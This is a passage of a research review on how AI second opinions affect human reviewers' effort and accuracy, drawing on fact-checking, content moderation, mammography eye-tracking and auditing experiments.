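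In the first round, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's estimate of the chance that a statement was true. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the estimate was 100% than when it was 50%. That comparison alone doesn't prove the AI caused the difference, since the statements it rated at 100% might also have been quicker to check.

The second round gives better evidence on this, because it included statements for which participants saw no AI assessment and knew only what share of the statements were true overall. About 2,000 people judged eight statements under each of five arrangements, in random order. Showing the AI's assessment of every statement cut the average time from 48.3 to 44.6 seconds. The share of statements for which people reported using an outside source fell from 69.4% to 63.0%, and clicks on the Google link fell from 41.8% to 37.2%.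 Accuracy still rose from 68.9% to 72.3%.

The next table breaks down the changes according to the AI's assessment. The last column is an estimate of how often people would have been right if they had relied only on what they knew or found out themselves.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | Time | Use of outside sources | Accuracy of people's own information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | −4.4 seconds | −7.4 points | −2.7 points |
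| 25% to 75% | −1.0 seconds | −2.9 points | +0.2 points |
| Above 75% | −7.0 seconds | −10.6 points | −0.3 points |
| All statements | −3.7 seconds | −6.4 points | −0.1 points |

People cut back mostly where the AI was confident, as a reviewer weighing effort against benefit would. They did not look harder where it was unsure, even though its uncertainty was a sign that the answer was in doubt. They spent one second less on those statements, which could easily be chance, and also used outside sources slightly less.

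The drop in effort did little harm partly because it was small, only a few seconds per statement, and because it was concentrated on statements where the AI could provide the most information. The effort people made without AI also added little to their accuracy. They spent 48 seconds on each statement, often using a search engine, and got 68.9% right, while answering "true" every time would have been right about 65% of the time.

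The exception is statements that the AI rated as probably false, for which people's own information became less accurate by an estimated 2.7 percentage points (standard error 1.3). Such confident "false" ratings were uncommon, so the overall figure barely changed.

In making these estimates of lost accuracy, Agarwal and colleagues assume that time, clicks and reported use of sources capture every way in which seeing the AI's figure affects the quality of people's own research. The circuit-board experiment gives reason to doubt this. If some participants opened the same pages but read them less carefully, the last column would understate the loss. The overall rise in accuracy doesn't depend on this assumption.

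A bigger source of error was that people gave their own opinions too much weight. When the AI put the chance of truth below 33% or above 69%, participants in the first round would have been right more often if they had just copied it. They were badly overconfident, and 29% of the statements they rated as certainly false were true. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while making people give the AI's figure its proper weight would add only 0.1, because they mostly trusted the AI about as much as they should have.

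Making the AI's message less precise didn't restore the effort. When participants saw only three possible figures, 24%, 57% or 81%, corresponding roughly to "likely false", "uncertain" and "likely true", they took as long and were as accurate as when they saw exact figures. Accuracy was highest, at 74.9%, when the AI decided the clear cases and people judged only the uncertain ones.

Agarwal and colleagues also estimated the effect of using GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model as of mid-2026, with web search. It classified 86.4% of a sample of 5,000 statements correctly, compared with 73.3% for the model in the experiment. If people made every decision after seeing its assessments, they would be right an estimated 83.0% of the time, less often than the model alone. Under the best division of labour, people would still handle 13.9% of statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but this would add just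 0.4 percentage points to accuracy.

This projection involved no new experiment with people. It assumes that people respond the same way to "90% likely to be true" whichever model produced the figure. It may also understate the newer model's accuracy, since the researchers checked 20 of its apparent errors and found that in 12 the official answer was wrong or ambiguous. They did not project effort, but the newer model is confident far more often, and confidence led participants to search less. With the same habits, participants would presumably search less overall than they did with GPT-4o.

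These results are little help in predicting how people search for rare flaws. About a third of the statements were false, and missing a false one had no worse consequences for participants than doubting a true one. The consequences are much worse if a mammogram reader saves seven seconds because the AI seems confident and the AI is wrong.

### Raters who slow down

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) studied a similar task with a practical purpose, checking factual claims written by an AI. They collected 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model and asked online workers to rate whether each was accurate. They also built an AI rater that searched the web, picked out evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The AI rater was right on 87.7% of sentences, and individual human raters were right on 75.1%. But on the 280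 sentences where the AI was least confident, combined human ratings were right on 71.3% and the AI on 60.5%.

Raters worked more slowly in the waves of the study that included AI assistance. In the first wave, when nobody had help, they completed 25.2 ratings an hour. In the second wave, nine groups had different forms of help and a tenth had none, and the average across all ten was 14.2 ratings an hour.

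These figures can't show how much of the slowdown came from assistance, let alone whether any particular form of it made people more careful. The second wave used only sentences on which the AI was less confident, which were also harder for people, and the hourly average includes the group without help. The apparent reversal of the Wikipedia experiment's result may therefore not be real.

Raters might take longer with AI assistance because the AI raises a doubt and they check the claim more thoroughly, or simply because they have several more paragraphs to read. Completion times can't separate these explanations, but raters' performance on sentences the AI got wrong gives some indication, since more thorough checking should help them catch the AI's mistakes and extra reading would not necessarily do so.

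When raters saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict together, they did worse than unaided raters on sentences the AI got wrong. They did much better when the AI was right, reaching 86%, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. We would expect this pattern if raters read the AI's case and were persuaded by it. Any extra time they spent did not make them harder to mislead.

Another group saw two AI arguments, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate", which gave them twice as much text as any other group. Yet they did no better than unaided raters, whether the AI's original verdict was right or wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the amount of text may have led people to disengage. If so, longer times in this group would be a poor sign of effort.

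Raters did best when they saw search results and quotations from web pages, without any reasoning or verdict. Their accuracy on sentences the AI had judged correctly was 79.3%, eight points higher than without help. On sentences the AI had got wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% for unaided raters, a difference that could be due to chance. These raters had to reach their own conclusions, so they must have spent at least some of their time weighing evidence. But the AI had done the searching for them, so it is hard to say that they worked harder than someone who had to do their own searching.

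Much of any slowdown seems more likely to come from reading the AI's output than from extra checking, though raters seem to have done more real checking when the AI's verdict was hidden. A fairer test would give one group irrelevant text of the same length, or separately record the time raters spent on the AI's output and on their own research.

The benefits of assistance also didn't last. By a third wave, when many raters had more practice, unaided accuracy had risen to 82.7%. On the hardest sentences, showing evidence alone no longer improved results, and showing the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence made results worse. The average pace, which again combined raters with and without help, slowed further to 13.0 ratings an hour. People usually speed up with practice, as the circuit-board students did, but these raters may have learned to check more carefully for reasons unrelated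 to the AI.

### Reporting illegal posts

The best available experiment on AI second opinions in content moderation concerns ordinary users who report posts, not the moderators who receive the reports. Moderators should be ideal subjects for this research, because platforms employ thousands of them to judge posts that software has also judged.

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, platforms must let users report illegal content and explain why it is illegal. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) built a mock social network and recruited 450 people living in Germany. Each one scrolled through 12 posts, two of which broke German criminal law, for instance by inciting crime or advertising drugs. Participants had to choose the relevant legal provision and write an explanation.

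A third of the participants had no AI help. Another third saw a single provision that the AI recommended, with a short reason. The rest saw arguments for and against several provisions but no recommendation. In both AI groups, the advice was right for one of the illegal posts and deliberately wrong for the other.

When the advice was wrong, 74% of people who saw arguments for and against chose the right provision, compared with 46% of those who saw a recommendation, even though the arguments also favoured the wrong provision over its rivals. The gap was largest when the AI favoured a plausible provision that was nearly right. It was smaller when the AI pointed to an irrelevant law, which people often rejected under either design. When the advice was right, the two groups did about equally well, with 82% and 87% correct.

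When the advice was correct, people who saw the arguments also took longer to decide, with a median of 236 seconds against 204 for people who saw a recommendation, though the statistical evidence for a difference is borderline. Some of the extra time must have gone on reading, since there were more arguments to read. But the slower design also made people better at resisting the AI's mistakes, which did not happen with the DeepMind raters who saw a verdict and its reasoning. This improvement is at least consistent with more thought.

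The study doesn't show that either design made people try harder than they would have without AI. Sekwenz and colleagues compare accuracy and decision times only between the two AI designs, and people who weighed arguments for and against chose better provisions than people who used the other design. The only measure they compare across all three groups, including the one without AI, is the quality of the written explanations, which two trained coders rated for detail and depth of reasoning. Quality did not differ reliably between the groups.

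Users who report two posts in a quarter of an hour are a poor guide to how professional moderators would behave. Moderators decide hundreds of posts in a shift and know the rules better, but they also work to targets, which may leave them little time to think through competing arguments. Their behavior could therefore differ from that of users in either direction.

Companies have started using AI for second opinions without publishing much about how this affects staff. In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it had begun asking large language models for a second opinion on some content before taking enforcement action, saying it wanted to make fewer mistakes. Meta didn't specify in the announcement whether the first opinion came from a person or another program, or whether human reviewers would see the language model's conclusion. Without those details, it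 is unclear whether this is advice-first review, post-decision review or one program checking another.

In its integrity report for the first quarter of 2025, Meta said that language models were beginning to outperform people in some policy areas. It was also using them to remove posts from the review queue when the models classified them, with high confidence, as breaking no rules. If software removes the easy posts, the average time spent on each remaining post will rise even if moderators are no more attentive, and anyone comparing averages before and after could mistake this for greater care.

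No platform appears to have published data on how working moderators' time, search or attention changes when a language model judges the same posts. The Digital Services Act requires transparency reports, but these cover staffing and performance, such as the number of moderators and the accuracy of automated tools. Meta and its competitors could probably measure effort quite easily by hiding the AI's opinion on a random sample of posts and comparing how long moderators took and what they missed with and without it.

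### Artificial partners and physical effort

The most direct evidence that a software partner can make people try harder comes from exercise. In the 1920s the German psychologist Otto Köhler asked members of a Berlin rowing club to lift weights until exhausted, alone and in groups. Weaker members often kept going for longer in a group, particularly when their partners were moderately stronger. Psychologists call this the Köhler effect and usually explain it by a wish to keep up with a better partner and a reluctance to let the team down.

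In a 2014 experiment, the exercise psychologist Deborah Feltz and colleagues tested whether computer-generated partners could raise people's effort. Students played an exercise game in which they held plank positions for as long as they could. Those with a slightly stronger artificial partner held on longer than those who exercised alone, but the gain was larger for students who thought their partner was human.

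Robots have had mixed effects on other tasks. *Lean back or lean in?* cites a 2012 experiment by Riether and colleagues in which a robot's presence affected performance on simple and complex tasks much as a human's did. It also describes a 2020 experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis in which people filled gift bags with cotton balls alone, with a person or with a robot. The number of bags they filled did not differ, but people working with the robot tended to report the least effort. Neither study found a clear increase like the one in the exercise game.

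There is good reason to doubt that the Köhler effect carries over to most checking. In the exercise experiments, the team's result typically depends on whoever gives up first, so the weaker partner's effort is indispensable, and a skilled partner can spur them to hold a plank longer. When a person and an AI look for flaws, it is usually enough for one of them to find each flaw. If the stronger checker is good, the weaker one can stop trying with little effect on the result, so a skilled partner gives a reviewer a reason to try less.

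The physical tasks are also much easier to monitor. A person holding a plank can see that her partner is still going, and both of them know when she stops. A reviewer can stop paying attention without anyone noticing, including herself, as the circuit-board students may have done. Holding a plank also requires little besides persistence, whereas someone who looks at a mammogram for another minute may still not recognise the shadow.

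Some review rules make each person's contribution indispensable. In the same January 2025 announcement, Meta said it would more often require several reviewers to agree before taking something down. Under such a rule, a harmful post stays up if even one reviewer misses the problem, much as a plank team's time ends when one partner drops. If one of the reviewers were a slightly better AI, and the others could see how they compared with it, the exercise results suggest that some of them might try harder. The closest experiments so far haven't combined these conditions.

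## Radiology experiments that track where readers look

In the circuit-board experiment, the computer logged where students moved a mouse, which is only a rough guide to where they looked. Radiology researchers can record eye movements directly. In their two main mammography experiments, readers seemed to look slightly less at cases where the AI had missed a cancer, and to shift their attention towards the places it marked.

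### What an eye tracker records

The eye tracker shines two infrared lights from in front of the screen onto the reader's eyes, and a camera uses the reflections to locate the point she is looking at, according to *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America.

When people look at a picture, their eyes rest on one spot for a fraction of a second, which is called a fixation, and then jump to the next. They see fine detail only near the point of fixation, so a reader whose eyes never land near a small cancer will probably miss it. Researchers count and time fixations. They also measure coverage, the share of the image close to at least one fixation, and dwell time, the total time spent looking at a particular region, such as the cancer.

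Measures of where readers look track effort more closely than total reading time does, because a reader can search less of the breast without finishing any sooner. A short reading time also doesn't necessarily mean low effort, because good readers tend to be quick. *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology*, a 2014 review, associates correct decisions with less total viewing time.

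Eye tracking can also help explain a miss. Radiology researchers call a miss a search error if the reader never looked at the cancer, a recognition error if she looked at it only briefly, and a decision error if she looked at it for some time and still dismissed it. Only search errors are clearly a failure to look.

### Cancers that the AI missed

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested 10 readers from England's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms without AI, then judged the same 60 six weeks later with Lunit, a commercial AI program that marked any region with a suspicion score of 10 or more out of 100.

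The researchers deliberately included many cases that the program, Lunit, had gotten wrong. Of the 60 women in the test, 40 had cancer, and Lunit had missed 14 of them. It had also raised false alarms on 14 of the 20 healthy women.

On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers caught to five or six. With AI, readers also made slightly fewer fixations on these cases, 0.44 per second instead of 0.47. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers as attributing the undetected cancers to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses".

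The change in looking seems too small to explain the change in detection. At those rates, a reader would make about 14 fixations in half a minute without AI and 13 with it. She could miss a cancer if the lost fixation was the one that would have landed on it, but it's hard to believe this happened so often. Perhaps the average hides a bigger change, such as readers looking at the AI's marks elsewhere in the breast instead of at the cancer. The measure may also leave a lot out. People usually make around three fixations a second when they examine a picture, but the rate here is only about half a fixation a second. Since each fixation lasts about half a second, they account for only a quarter of the reading time.

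Another possibility is that readers saw the cancers and dismissed them. The results for healthy women fit this explanation quite well. Of the 14 women the AI wrongly flagged, the typical reader recalled 11 without AI and eight or nine with it, whereas readers who obeyed the AI would have recalled more. So readers recalled fewer women with AI, whether or not the women had cancer. A stricter decision threshold would produce this pattern even if nobody searched any less.

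The AI's scores may have encouraged this. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a healthy woman's mammogram on which the program displayed three marks, scored 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious on it when working alone, but only two did with the AI. A score of 10 is close to an all-clear, so readers may have found these false alarms reassuring.

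In the AI round, readers took a median of 25 seconds on mammograms with no AI marks and 34 seconds on those with four or more. This compares different mammograms, all read with AI, so it doesn't show that AI made readers slower or more careful overall. Each mark is one more thing to inspect, and mammograms with many marks may be harder to read even without AI.

### The trouble with a fixed order

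Every reader in this experiment worked without AI first, so the effect of the AI can't be separated from any effect of seeing the images a second time. The effect of repetition can be large. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 33 radiologists read the same 60 chest X-rays in four sessions at least two weeks apart, and they were about 80 seconds faster per patient in the last session than in the first. Across the paper's experiments, AI changed the time per patient by about six seconds.

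Practice could easily account for a 6% fall in the fixation rate. It explains the fall in sensitivity less well, because people don't usually get worse at finding cancers on a second attempt. But a reader who recalled nearly everyone the first time might have recalled fewer people the second time even without the AI. The researchers could have separated these effects from the AI's by having half the readers start with the AI.

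A small Japanese experiment reversed the order of the readings and found the opposite result. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists looked for lung nodules in 180 chest X-rays, first with boxes around suspicious areas and then, at least two weeks later, without them. The researchers placed the boxes themselves to imitate an AI that was right 80% of the time. On images where the box correctly marked a nodule, radiologists spent 4.9 seconds longer than they did without boxes, and their gaze covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs.

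The extra time and coverage may be a rare case of an AI second opinion increasing effort, but the order of the sessions could also explain them. In both experiments, people searched less in the second session, with or without AI. The boxes did clearly guide radiologists' eyes, since they reached the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner with the boxes, even though they were new to the images.

The results for individual radiologists show how little these averages can reveal about missed nodules. Twelve of the X-rays contained a nodule but no box. One radiologist found eight of these nodules without AI but only two when the other images had boxes. The other two radiologists did slightly better in the session with boxes. Yet on the correctly marked images, the first radiologist looked a little longer and more widely with the boxes than without. A hospital that tracked gaze only on those images would have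 thought this radiologist was checking more carefully with AI.

It is not unusual for accuracy to drop sharply when an AI is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The suggestions were right on the first ten and wrong on 12 of the other 40. Inexperienced radiologists rated mammograms correctly about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did so 82% and 46% of the time. These gaps overstate the harm from wrong suggestions compared with working alone, because correct suggestions also improve accuracy, but they suggest that experience only partly protects radiologists.

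### Effort that moved

*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025) measured more aspects of the search and used an AI that had not been deliberately weakened. Twelve Dutch screening radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, both with and without the AI, a program called Transpara. It put each examination in a risk category, and radiologists could click a button to see which regions it had marked as suspicious.

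| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time | 29.4 seconds | 30.8 seconds |
| Share of the breast covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Time looking at the cancer, where there was one | 4.4 seconds | 5.4 seconds |
| Time before first looking at the cancer | 3.4 seconds | 3.8 seconds |
| Cancers recalled | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| Healthy women not recalled | 89.0% | 91.1% |

Reading time hardly changed with AI, and the small difference could be due to chance. But radiologists covered about a seventh less of the breast and spent nearly a quarter longer looking at the cancers, and both changes were statistically reliable. Someone who measured only time would have concluded that the AI made no difference to effort, or, if they measured only coverage, that it reduced effort. Together, the results are best described as radiologists moving their effort from the rest of the breast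 to the places that looked suspicious.

*Sharper screening: AI boosts radiologist accuracy and focus*, a summary on HealthManagement.org, reports that radiologists also spent less time on examinations the program rated low risk and more on those it rated medium-high. The reviewer in the earlier model behaved the same way when the AI flagged some items and not others. Gommers told RSNA that low scores probably reassured radiologists, while high scores prompted a second, more careful look. The second opinion therefore probably raised effort on examinations with high scores.

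Whether this is an improvement depends on how good the AI is. The AI here was very good, and radiologists' overall accuracy rose from 0.93 to 0.97, measured as the area under a curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, the vision scientist Jeremy Wolfe wrote in an editorial that the AI alone did better than the radiologists using it. With such a program, spending less time on the rest of the breast does little harm. But any cancer it doesn't mark is in the area that radiologists now search less.

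Gommers and colleagues looked for this kind of harm by sorting the missed cancers into search, recognition and decision errors, and found no reliable change in any of the three. This is mildly reassuring, but radiologists missed cancers in only 165 readings without AI and 115 with it, so there were few errors of each kind to compare. Few of the misses would have involved a cancer that the AI had also missed.

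The way radiologists used the button may have protected them. They searched more widely before switching on the marks and concentrated on the marked regions afterwards, so they did most of their broad search before they knew which regions the AI had marked. But they could see the risk category from the start, so that search was only partly independent of the AI.

Researchers tend to interpret the same change in gaze according to how well the readers performed. Gommers and colleagues, whose radiologists became more accurate, described the narrower coverage as a more efficient search, while Taib and colleagues, whose readers missed more, described a smaller reduction in looking as reduced effort. *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025) found that radiologists looked around less when they filled in a structured report than when they wrote free text, whether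 or not an AI had completed part of the structured report in advance. A new form can evidently change gaze as an AI can, and few people would call that change reduced effort.

### Treating the AI as an independent witness

People can lose accuracy even when they search just as much, if they combine the AI's opinion with their own badly. The largest experiment on this is by Agarwal and colleagues, two of whom also ran the Wikipedia experiment. It involved 227 professional radiologists and 324 patients. Radiologists estimated the probability that each patient had various chest conditions, with the patient's medical history, an AI's probabilities, both, or neither. The experiment didn't use an eye tracker, but the software recorded time and clicks.

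The AI slowed radiologists slightly. They took about 154 seconds per patient without AI or medical history, and the AI added 5.9 seconds, or 4%. As with the DeepMind raters, they may have spent the extra time reading the AI's output. The AI added no time for radiologists who could earn a bonus for accuracy, compared with 11 seconds for the others. The bonus might have already made them careful, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

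The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's, but on average they became no more accurate. They did better when the AI predicted with confidence that a condition was absent, and worse when its prediction was uncertain.

Radiologists did worse with the AI partly because they gave its opinion too little weight. That alone could not have made them worse, because someone who moves too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the truth. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists also treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, when both came largely from the same X-ray.

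The model they used to test this works with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. A radiologist with both opinions ends up with

log(final odds) = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × log(her own odds)

Someone who combines the two perfectly has b and d both equal to 1, and counts only what the AI's evidence adds to what she already knows. In the version that best fitted the radiologists' answers, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, and the radiologists counted the AI's evidence as if they had never seen the X-ray.

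Suppose that 15% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 30%, and the AI puts it at 40%. If the AI's estimate is based only on the same shadow, it adds no new information, and she should stay at 30%. If she treats it as independent evidence and gives it full weight, she ends up at 62%, higher than either estimate. With the weights estimated for real radiologists, she ends up at 40%, because giving the AI too little weight limits the error from double-counting.

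The same mistake might explain some of the cancers missed in the mammography experiment. A reader who half-suspects a faint shadow may take the AI's failure to flag it as separate evidence that nothing is there, even though the AI missed it for the same reason she was unsure. She would then be wrong despite having searched thoroughly. This is speculation, because Taib and colleagues didn't ask readers for probabilities, but it would fit a large loss of sensitivity with little change in gaze.

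The finding that AI brings no average benefit may not apply to newer systems, because the program tested came from a 2019 research project. The study also measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five specialists, since many chest conditions have no definitive test. Gommers and colleagues found a clear benefit with a stronger program and confirmed cancers. Radiologists could still double-count evidence when using newer programs, though, because any AI that reads the same image will use some of the same evidence they do.

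### When cancer is rare

Two-thirds of the women in Taib and colleagues' test had cancer, as did half of those in Gommers and colleagues' test, compared with about six in 1,000 in ordinary screening. Researchers include so many cancers to keep the tests a practical length. If an AI misses a tenth of cancers, a reader would have to go through about 23,000 ordinary mammograms to encounter 14 that it missed, which would take more than 190 hours of eye tracking at 30 seconds per mammogram.

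The drawback is that a negative AI result means something quite different in the test than in ordinary screening. Lunit found no cancer in 20 of the 60 cases, but 14 of those 20 women had it. In ordinary screening, if an AI missed a tenth of cancers, about one in 1,600 of the women it cleared would have the disease. Relaxing when the AI finds nothing is therefore fairly reasonable in the clinic, even though it is a serious mistake in the test.

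The overall harm would also be smaller in the clinic. Suppose 60 of 10,000 women screened have cancer. If the AI misses six of these cancers and readers' sensitivity on them falls from 71% to 39%, readers miss about two more cancers than they would have without the AI. The AI's marks would offset this if they raised readers' sensitivity on the other 54 by about four percentage points. If the AI instead missed 35% of cancers, as it did in the test, readers would miss nearly seven more than without it, and the marks would have to raise sensitivity on the rest by 17 points. So we can infer little about the net effect of AI on screening from the 32-point fall, although the fall matters a great deal to the women whose cancers the AI misses.

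Wolfe, quoted by Hall (2025) in *Mammography Study*, notes that people miss more targets as the targets become rarer, and puts the share of women with cancer in North American screening at about 0.4%. Even if an AI removed half of the women from the queue, and none of those with cancer, the share among the rest would rise only to 0.8%. Readers in a test full of cancers are probably more vigilant at the start than they would be at work, so the AI could reduce their vigilance more. A tired radiologist in her third hour of normal mammograms might gain more from a mark that makes her stop and look.

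There are also reasons to expect radiologists to rely on AI more in the clinic than in the test. Lunit was wrong on nearly half of the test cases, which may have made readers wary of it. A radiologist who has used a good program for a year has seen it make few mistakes and may trust it more. Paola Clauser, a radiologist at the Medical University of Vienna, warns in an editorial quoted by Hall that even experienced radiologists might then fail to notice if the program performs worse after a software update.

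Test sets are good for studying how readers respond to an image when the AI is right or wrong about it, because researchers know where the cancer is and can show the same image with correct or incorrect AI output. They can't establish how much radiologists search on an ordinary day, because the readers knew they were in an experiment, no patient's care depended on their readings, and Gommers and colleagues' radiologists didn't have the earlier mammograms they would normally use for comparison.

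## Experiments with auditors and code reviewers

Auditors and code reviewers rarely get an answer as definite as a biopsy result. An auditor may have to judge a bank's estimate of how many loans will go bad over several years, and a code reviewer may object to a function that works but will confuse the next programmer. In experiments, auditors tend to discount an AI's advice when it contradicts a client, while code reviewers tend to accept the problems an AI points out, but neither response is clear evidence that they worked harder.

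### What an auditor does about a contradiction

Many figures in company accounts are estimates. A bank, for instance, has to set aside an allowance for loans it doesn't expect to recover, and the right amount depends on what the property behind each loan would sell for. Auditors usually check such an estimate by testing how the client arrived at it, and they often ask a specialist in their own firm for a second opinion.

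If the specialist's figure is very different from the client's, the auditor can trace the gap to a particular assumption, ask the client to justify it, compare it with outside data or examine more of the loans. She then decides whether to propose an adjustment (a correction to the accounts). Commerford and Holman (2022) write in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors’ Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists* that audit standards require her to review the specialist's assumptions and consider what the findings imply for the client's estimate. They note that in practice, auditors sometimes just scan the specialist's memo for its conclusion or treat contrary evidence as irrelevant.

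Effort here shows in the extra testing, not in the adjustment. An auditor could accept the specialist's figure without checking anything and propose a large adjustment, or she could spend two days on the client's property valuations and conclude that the client was right. The size of the adjustment measures reliance, meaning how much weight she gives the specialist's view. Most of the audit experiments on AI measure reliance, so they show what auditors do with a second opinion but not how hard they work because of it.

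### The same evidence from a person or an AI

Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Man Versus Machine*, tested whether auditors treat contrary evidence differently when it comes from an AI. According to a working version of the paper, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, 170 auditors from the Big Four accounting firms, with about four years' experience on average, each played the auditor of a fictional bank.

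The auditor's firm had estimated the bank's loan losses and concluded that the bank might be overstating its earnings by $28 million because its assumptions about property prices were too optimistic. The bank was confident in its method and preferred not to change anything. Some participants read that the firm's in-house valuation specialists had produced the estimate, and others read that its AI system, Amadeus, had produced it. The evidence and the assurances about its accuracy and reliability were otherwise identical.

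The researchers also varied how the bank had valued the property. In one version, loan officers and analysts used their judgement. In the other, the bank applied market data uniformly. It had used only the two most aggressive of the three price indices that the auditor's firm consulted, although this method looks more objective than the first.

| How the bank valued property | Average adjustment, human specialists | Average adjustment, AI system |
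|---|---|---|
| Staff judgement | $22.1 million | $19.9 million |
| Market data | $19.8 million | $11.2 million |

When the bank used market data, auditors proposed correcting 71% of the disputed amount if people had raised the objection, but only 40% if the AI had. When the bank relied on staff judgement, the gap was about $2 million and could easily be due to chance.

It is less certain that the bank's method matters. The researchers left out 29 people who gave wrong answers about where the evidence came from or how the bank had made its estimate. Including them raises the one-sided p-value for the effect of the bank's method on the AI discount from 0.02 to 0.16. The $8.6 million gap in the bottom row is much larger relative to its margin of error.

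These results suggest that disagreement doesn't always make people work harder. Every participant saw the same $28 million disagreement, but an auditor who decides that the other side is probably wrong has little reason to test further, and an AI seems easier to dismiss than a colleague.

However, the participants had no way to show extra effort. They read the case and named a figure, but couldn't examine more loans or question the bank. We don't know whether the auditors who doubted the AI would have dropped the matter in a real audit or investigated further.

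They may have had a practical reason to hold back. Participants thought that evidence from the AI was less likely to persuade the bank's management than evidence from human specialists. An auditor has to defend an adjustment to a client who doesn't want it, and may not want to do so based on a computer's estimate. The researchers found the same pattern after controlling for this belief, and also after controlling for doubts about the AI's expertise. Unfamiliarity could also be part of the explanation, since only 4% of participants had worked with AI on an audit.

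### When auditors stop discounting the AI

Commerford and Holman repeated the comparison with 98 audit managers and a different estimate, an insurer's reserve for future claims. The firm's specialist, human or AI, again put the shortfall at $28 million. Some managers received a brief outline of the specialist's method and assumptions, and others received a thorough explanation.

Managers proposed smaller adjustments with the brief outline if the specialist was an AI than if it was human. When the explanation was thorough, they relied on the AI more and on the human less, so they treated the two about equally. Commerford and Holman think the fuller explanation let managers think harder about the evidence instead of judging it by its source.

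If so, thinking harder raised reliance on the AI and lowered reliance on the human, so nobody could have inferred a manager's effort from the size of her adjustment. But the experiment varied the length and detail of the memo, not how hard people thought about it. A detailed memo might make an unfamiliar system look more credible even to someone who only skims it. Gies College of Business (2025) reports on a later study by Commerford and Jenny Ulla in which reliance also depended on how a firm described the AI's ability to adapt.

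*Is sophistication always better?* (Koreff and Perreault, 2022) examined the influence of the auditor's boss. According to Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment*, 84 auditors assessed a client's valuation of one of its businesses. The case contained planted errors and inconsistencies, which implied that the valuation was too high. Participants learned that the partner in charge thought previous audits had been either too sceptical or not sceptical enough, and that their data-analysis tool was either more or less sophisticated than others on the market.

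When the partner thought auditors had been too sceptical, those who believed their tool was sophisticated gave too much weight to evidence that favoured the client, while those who believed it was less sophisticated did not. When the partner was worried about too little scepticism, the tool's perceived sophistication made no difference. Koreff and Perreault attribute the pattern to how auditors expected the partner to evaluate them.

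The tool in this experiment analysed data rather than giving a second opinion, and the researchers measured how auditors weighed evidence, not how much they looked for. Still, the result suggests that the model of the reviewer and the AI may be too simple. In the model, the reviewer loses something if the AI exposes a flaw she missed, and nothing if she reports one. If her boss dislikes objections, she also loses something by reporting a flaw, and expecting to answer for her judgement could make her less inclined to find fault.

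Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2026), in *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?*, offer a more personal explanation. They asked experienced auditors to rank their professional skills, and most put data analytics and IT near the bottom. Some auditors then wrote about their strongest skills and others about their weakest. All of them then assessed a client's choice of discount rate, which determines how much future income is worth today. In every version of the case, a valuation specialist pointed out that the client's rate was aggressive. The versions differed only in how heavily the specialist had relied on AI.

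Auditors who had written about their weakest skills gave less weight to advice that relied heavily on AI and thought the specialist was less competent, while those who had written about their strongest skills did not discount the advice. A second experiment added a neutral group, who wrote about their commute to work (Moone, 2026, *Study*). Auditors who had written about their strengths gave more weight to advice that relied heavily on AI than this group did. Peecher and colleagues conclude that auditors who feel their expertise is becoming obsolete discount AI partly to protect themselves.

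The specialist was right in every version, so relying on the advice more always led to a better audit. We therefore can't tell whether the writing exercise made auditors more discerning or just more trusting. If it made them more trusting, it would do harm whenever the AI was wrong. A version with some bad advice would distinguish the two, and a record of which documents auditors consulted would show whether their effort changed as well.

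### Looking for effort in an audit

One of the few audit experiments to come closer to measuring effort is Pearson (2025), *The effects of work division and technology on auditor engagement and performance*, which used accounting students as stand-ins for inexperienced auditors. Some students divided the work with a colleague, some divided it with a technological tool, and some did it all themselves. Those who shared it with a colleague performed significantly worse than the other two groups and were less likely to engage with the work.

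This looks like social loafing with a human partner but not with a machine. It is consistent with the signs of loafing in the circuit-board experiment, because the robot there had inspected the same boards as the students, whereas Pearson's tool took over part of the work. A student who knows that a tool has done one half of the job has no reason to think it will catch her mistakes in the other half. An AI second opinion is more like the robot, so Pearson's result gives little reassurance that people won't loaf when they have one.

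*How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, a registered report proposal by Holmstrom and Peters, describes experiments that would measure effort much better. In a registered report, researchers set out their hypotheses and methods before they collect data. Holmstrom and Peters don't appear to have published any results.

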